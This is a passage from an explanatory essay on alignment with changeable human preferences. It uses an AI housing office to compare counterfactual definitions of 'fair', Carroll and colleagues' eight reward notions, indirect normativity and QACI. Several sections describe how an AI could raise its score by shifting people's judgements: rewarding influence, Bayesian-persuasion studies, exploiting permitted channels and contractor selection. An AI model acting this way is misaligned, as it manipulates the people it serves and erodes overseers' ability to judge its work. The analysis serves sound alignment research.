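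The AI could try to predict what people would say if someone described the program to them. But perhaps 30 per cent would call deleting it harmful if it were described as "a recording", and 70 per cent if it were described as "a companion". Whoever writes the description, possibly the AI itself, would then decide the answer.

The computer scientist Conitzer points out that people can't give examples of options they could never have dreamed of, and so uses an analogy. In a series of imagined memoirs, humans serve the interests of ants in various ways, but none of the arrangements seems completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view.

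### Two populations growing apart

Suppose the office keeps a list of several hundred yes-or-no cases, and living and imagined residents agree on all of them when the AI starts. Each year, one population or the other reverses its verdict on 2 per cent of the cases, which we can treat as random. The share of cases on which they still agree after t years is

½ + ½ × 0.96ᵗ

| Years since the AI started | Cases on which the two populations agree |
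|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 25 | 68% |
| 50 | 56% |

If usage changed at random, the imagined residents would eventually predict living residents' verdicts no better than a coin toss. Real usage wouldn't change at random, and shared needs would keep many verdicts the same, but some differences would probably last. For example, if AI scheduling made shared kitchens pleasant to use, living residents might come to think it fair to give a family a flat without its own kitchen, while the imagined residents would still call it unfair.

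The people would also be different. Couples would meet at different times and have different children, so after forty years many adults in the imagined town would have no counterpart in the real one.

### A verdict from people who never lived

Suppose 90 per cent of living residents think it fair for tenants to swap flats. The AI estimates that most residents would have called this queue-jumping if AI had never influenced them, so it refuses a tenant's request to swap. When she appeals, she can't ask the people whose view decided her case for their reasons or try to change their minds, because they are imagined.

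The tenant's complaint would still be valid even if the AI's estimate were exactly right. Living residents can't vote to overrule the imagined ones. Old laws also bind people to the decisions of strangers, but those strangers existed, often left a record of their reasons, and usually left a way to repeal the law.

### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, examines whose judgement an AI should follow when it can change people's judgement. At each step, their model has a state of the world, s, and a person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person judges what the AI does. The AI takes an action, a, and the next pair of states comes from the probabilities

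T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Every cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same action can be good by one and bad by another. The model does not specify which reward function should be used to judge the action.

Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. Showing them scores −100 by Bob's original judgement, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new judgement showing more scores +100. An AI that scores each step by Bob's judgement at the time loses 100 on the first step, breaks even on the second and is ahead from the third. No policy is best by both judgements. They add that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify the right judgement.

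They compare eight notions of alignment:

| Notion | Whose judgement scores the AI | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Does so even more, since earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and may still reward influence |
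| Natural shifts reward | The person's at each step, as it would have been had the AI done nothing | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and may still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must leave the course of their views as it would have been | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each step, with the AI looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off within one step, and the AI is less capable |
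| Privileged reward | One judgement that the designers declare correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it may still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every judgement the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

The natural shifts reward is a counterfactual definition. Its AI chooses a policy that maximises the expected value of

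Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The formula averages over the judgements a person might have had, whereas the housing AI tries to find out which one they would have had. The constrained reward and ParetoUD also use the imagined world, but only to limit what the AI may do or to set a minimum standard. Final reward corresponds to plain deference with a December survey, and initial reward to a survey that closes before the AI starts.

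An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how a counterfactual definition can still reward influence. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he never pursues it. Without the AI, he would go on wanting this, so the AI persuades him to become a poet. He hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because he would still have approved if he had never tried poetry.

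The cautious notions avoid this, but they rule out too much. In most of the paper's examples, the constrained reward allows only inaction. It would stop the housing AI from placing wheelchair users in a building if doing so would make their neighbours care more about access. ParetoUD allows only inaction in Bob's case, since one of the two Bobs objects to anything else.

How strict ParetoUD is depends on how bad inaction is. Suppose the housing AI scores 0 on either reading if it leaves the flats empty. Allocating by need scores 4 on one reading and 0 on the other, so it passes. So does allocating by waiting time, which scores 0 and 9. A compromise that achieves 70 per cent of the maximum on each reading scores 2.8 and 6.3. None of the three matches or beats another on both readings, so ParetoUD allows all of them and leaves the office to choose.

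The examples are deliberately small, so they prove that each notion can fail, but not that it usually will. The model also assumes that designers know exactly how people's judgements would change, so better data wouldn't remove the failures. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose judgement should count.

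### The case for screening everything

With costs like these, it is tempting to let some AI influence back in. But full screening has an advantage that is easy to lose, which is that the AI's own policy can't affect what "fair" means. Suppose the office lets in one kind of influence, and the AI always learns which reading is correct. Ignoring the cost of its actions, its expected score is then

Σ_R P(R | π₀, c(π)) · V(R)

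where R is a reading of "fair", π₀ is the default policy, π is the AI's actual policy, c(π) is whatever the AI sends through the permitted channel, and V(R) is the best the AI can score on that reading. Through c(π), the AI can affect the probabilities again. With scores of 4 and 9, a channel that moves ten points of probability from "by need" to "by waiting time" is worth 0.5 to the AI, however harmless the channel looked when the office approved it.

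Under full screening, the office also does not have to judge which AI influence is good. If it allows an exception, it must foresee every use that a capable AI might find for that channel. The errors of full screening come from missing or outdated knowledge, whereas an AI that exploits an exception pushes usage towards whatever is easiest to score well on.

Full screening seems the better choice for a task that lasts a year, because two populations that started out the same will still agree about nearly everything. The argument is weaker for an AI that allocates flats for thirty years.

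### Screening out only one AI

The office could imagine a world without its own AI but with everyone else's. Residents there would know about the carpet cleaner if another AI had discovered it, and would have opinions about programs that imitate the dead. Their usage would also stay closer to that of living residents.

Every other AI's influence would then count as natural drift. In the earlier example of ten towns, removing one AI's campaign undid only a tenth of the shift.

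The contractor could also exploit this. Suppose it runs both the housing AI and a separate chatbot that answers tenants' questions, and earns more when the housing AI scores well. It could adjust the chatbot to praise patient queuing. The housing AI would gain nothing by campaigning itself, but the chatbot's influence would still change the housing AI's goal. The office would have to screen out everything the contractor controls, and might still miss a chatbot that another firm ran for the contractor.

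### Letting in facts but not persuasion

Another option is to tell the imagined residents whatever facts the AI has discovered but leave out its arguments and campaigns. This would deal with the carpet cleaner case. However, the leaflets in the original campaign could all have been accurate. An AI that chooses which facts to publish can choose the ones that make waiting time look fair.

Requiring the AI to publish everything it finds isn't enough, because it can choose what to investigate. Suppose residents will mean "by waiting time" if they think it at least 50 per cent likely that officials are bad at judging need, and they now think it 30 per cent likely. The AI designs a study that always reports a problem if officials judge need badly, and reports one three times in seven if they judge it well. It publishes the design and the result, and residents draw the conclusion the evidence supports.

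The chance that the study reports a problem is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. If it does, the probability that officials are bad at judging need is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to make residents switch.

| | Chance that residents switch to "by waiting time" | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 0 | 4.0 |
| A study that is always right | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| The study the AI designs | 0.6 | 7.0 |

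Residents' average belief after the study is still 30 per cent, so the AI hasn't misled them in any ordinary sense. Economists call this kind of influence *Bayesian persuasion*. It works because residents' usage changes suddenly when their belief reaches 50 per cent, and the AI can choose a study that raises their belief to just that level as often as possible.

An independent panel could decide what to investigate and which findings the imagined residents hear. The residents would then learn about the cleaner once other laboratories had confirmed it. The AI could still influence the panel by choosing which discoveries to mention first. The panel would also need a way to describe a finding without arguing for a conclusion.

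### Letting in side effects

The office might object only to influence that the AI chose because it would affect what "fair" means. It could then define "fair" by what residents would have meant if the AI had acted the way it would when the meaning was fixed in advance. This is still a counterfactual definition, though with an unusual default policy, so the AI has no motive to campaign for a different meaning.

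The neighbours who came to care about wheelchair access would now count, because the AI would have housed the wheelchair users anyway. But the residents who became fonder of queues through the app would also count, because the AI would have introduced the app whatever the term meant.

The contractor's selection of the AI makes this harder. Suppose the contractor tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest score. One version happens to write polite letters that make people value patience, and it scores highest because residents' usage moves towards the easier reading. The contractor then keeps that version because of its effect on meaning, even though the AI never chose its wording for that effect. The office would have to examine how the contractor picked the AI as well as how the AI picks its actions.

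### Restarting the imagined world

If the imagined world restarted from the real one every five years, its residents would learn about each discovery within five years. The two populations would then agree on at least 91 per cent of the yes-or-no cases in the example. But each restart would treat all earlier AI influence as the residents' own view, as with the moving baselines discussed earlier.

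An AI that stays in use after a restart has a reason to prepare for it. If it could score 4 or 9 every year, a ten-point shift just before a restart would be worth 0.5 a year, or 2.5 over the next five years. The office could remove this motive by scoring each AI only on its own five-year term and replacing it at the restart. Accidental influence would still build up, and a contractor that supplied every version would still profit from a shift.

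Restarting also doesn't guarantee people a fresh chance to object. Carroll and colleagues make this point about retraining an AI on people's latest preferences. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he may ask for more conspiracy theories.

### Giving the imagined people longer to think

All these exceptions admit some of the AI's influence. The office could instead imagine residents with more time and better information than they would have had. Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for goals of this kind, where designers specify a process for finding out what is good instead of stating what is good. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely enough for an AI to pursue.

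The basic idea is to imagine putting an exact computer model of a human being in an environment with very powerful computers. The simulated person can think for as long as necessary, and the AI adopts whatever values they settle on. The AI only has to reason about how this process would turn out, perhaps by studying or questioning living people. It doesn't have to run the process, which could take far more computing power than exists.

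Christiano didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Someone with enough time and computing power could work out whether a slight loss of patience is a harm, or consider programs that don't exist yet. But long reflection takes that person further from living people. After a thousand years of thought in a strange environment, the imagined person might have an idea of fairness that residents find less familiar than the one held by their counterparts in a town without AI.

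The person also might not reach good conclusions. They would need to be competent enough to see their own mistakes, and isolation or social pressure might distort their thinking in unforeseen ways. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* raises a related doubt about a different design. People's moral views may depend heavily on the status games they are playing, and some of those games make people want to freeze their views. More time to reflect wouldn't help someone who had decided not to reconsider.

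The AI might also regain some influence. If the imagined person tries to predict how the AI will respond to different values, the AI's behaviour affects their choice, much as the housing AI's reputation affected newspaper readers before it had acted. Designers can keep the AI's output out of the process, but a person with unlimited computing power could build a copy of the AI within the process. They could also build other AIs to help them think, and those might be just as manipulative as the AIs the definition was meant to exclude.

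*An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection that Christiano agreed was serious, but deliberately does not make it public. It is therefore hard to say how much the objection counts against his proposal. One commenter warns that blackmail could let a distant attacker take control of an AI, whether or not the AI's goal is indirect. Similarly, the property developer influenced the meaning of "fair" by promising to advertise if the device blocked the AI.

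### Putting a question into the past

The *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, tries to get the same kind of reflection from a particular person at a particular time. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, set it out mathematically at Orthogonal, a research group. It works roughly like this:

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a very large file of random data, called the question, while the user is there.
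2. The mathematical definition searches all possible worlds for ones that contain this file. It looks for short programs that can separate the file from the rest of the world and put another in its place.
3. It replaces the random data with a real request, such as to return a good way of scoring actions.
4. It follows the imagined world forward until the user writes an answer, which carries a long digital signature so that the definition can recognise it.
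5. It reads the answer as a piece of mathematics that gives a score to every action the AI could take.

The file has to be large because the signature alone takes up 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. In simplified form, the AI looks for the action a with the highest value of

Score(a) = Σ_w P(w) · u_w(a)

Here w is a hypothesis about which world contains the file and where in that world it sits, P(w) is the hypothesis's weight, and u_w is the scoring rule the user would have returned in that world. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, as do replacements that leave most of the world's past unchanged.

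The user's answer can ask to run the interval again with a new question, which might contain their notes so far. If an interval lasted a day, 365,000 of them would give the user a thousand years to think. The user would start each day with no memory of the previous one and would have only what they had written in the file.

The AI can't campaign to change the answer. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake explains that the scoring program ignores all input, so its true result is fixed before the AI does anything. The AI produces a single action, which Leake expects to be the construction of a better AI, and then stops. But the design does not screen out the influence of earlier AI systems, which a user who had talked to chatbots for years would bring into the interval.

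QACI has an advantage over an imagined town because it depends on one identifiable change, the contents of a file. But finding that file in a mathematical description of every possible world is very difficult. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, lists several ways the search could fail. Wrong matches might produce so much meaningless data that they outweigh the right ones. The search might also find a hostile future AI that imitates the user, so the sketch suggests strongly favouring matches that come causally before the AI. Leake and Persson try to prevent similar attacks by favouring the nearest matches in time. They also consider combining the scoring rules through a bargaining method that makes threats less effective than simple averaging would.

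Nobody could compute the definition exactly. The sketch relies on a powerful AI being able to make good guesses about it, on the grounds that even a human can make some helpful ones. It is also meant to let the imagined user choose a decision theory and work out how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly isn't convinced that people have to settle decision theory themselves instead of leaving it to an AI. In QACI, though, the definition has to find the user and replace the file before the user can help, so its designers can't leave those steps to the user.

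A long chain of intervals can also be unreliable even if each interval rarely fails. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going irreparably wrong, perhaps because the user had an accident or wrote something garbled, a chain of 365,000 would succeed only about 2.6 per cent of the time. Asking many slightly different versions of each question and discarding garbled answers would help, but it wouldn't catch a mistake that the user made in every version.

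A housing office would also have to explain why one person's reflections should decide what a whole town means by "fair". *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* accepts that QACI gives power to the user and says its designers intended this. If the user really wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds. The tenant who wanted to swap flats would know whose judgement had decided her case, but she might not think that person had any right to decide it.

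The Alignment Research Center, which works on getting AI systems to report what they know, favours leaving the reflection to living people. In a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, the center says that AI should keep people's options open and give them time and safety to work out what they want. People should decide when and how AI takes part, without pressure to deploy it just to stay competitive. For the housing office, this might mean letting flats for a year at a time while residents discuss what "fair" should mean. Nobody would be bound by the conclusions of an imaginary population, but the residents would reach their own after years of reading AI-written text.
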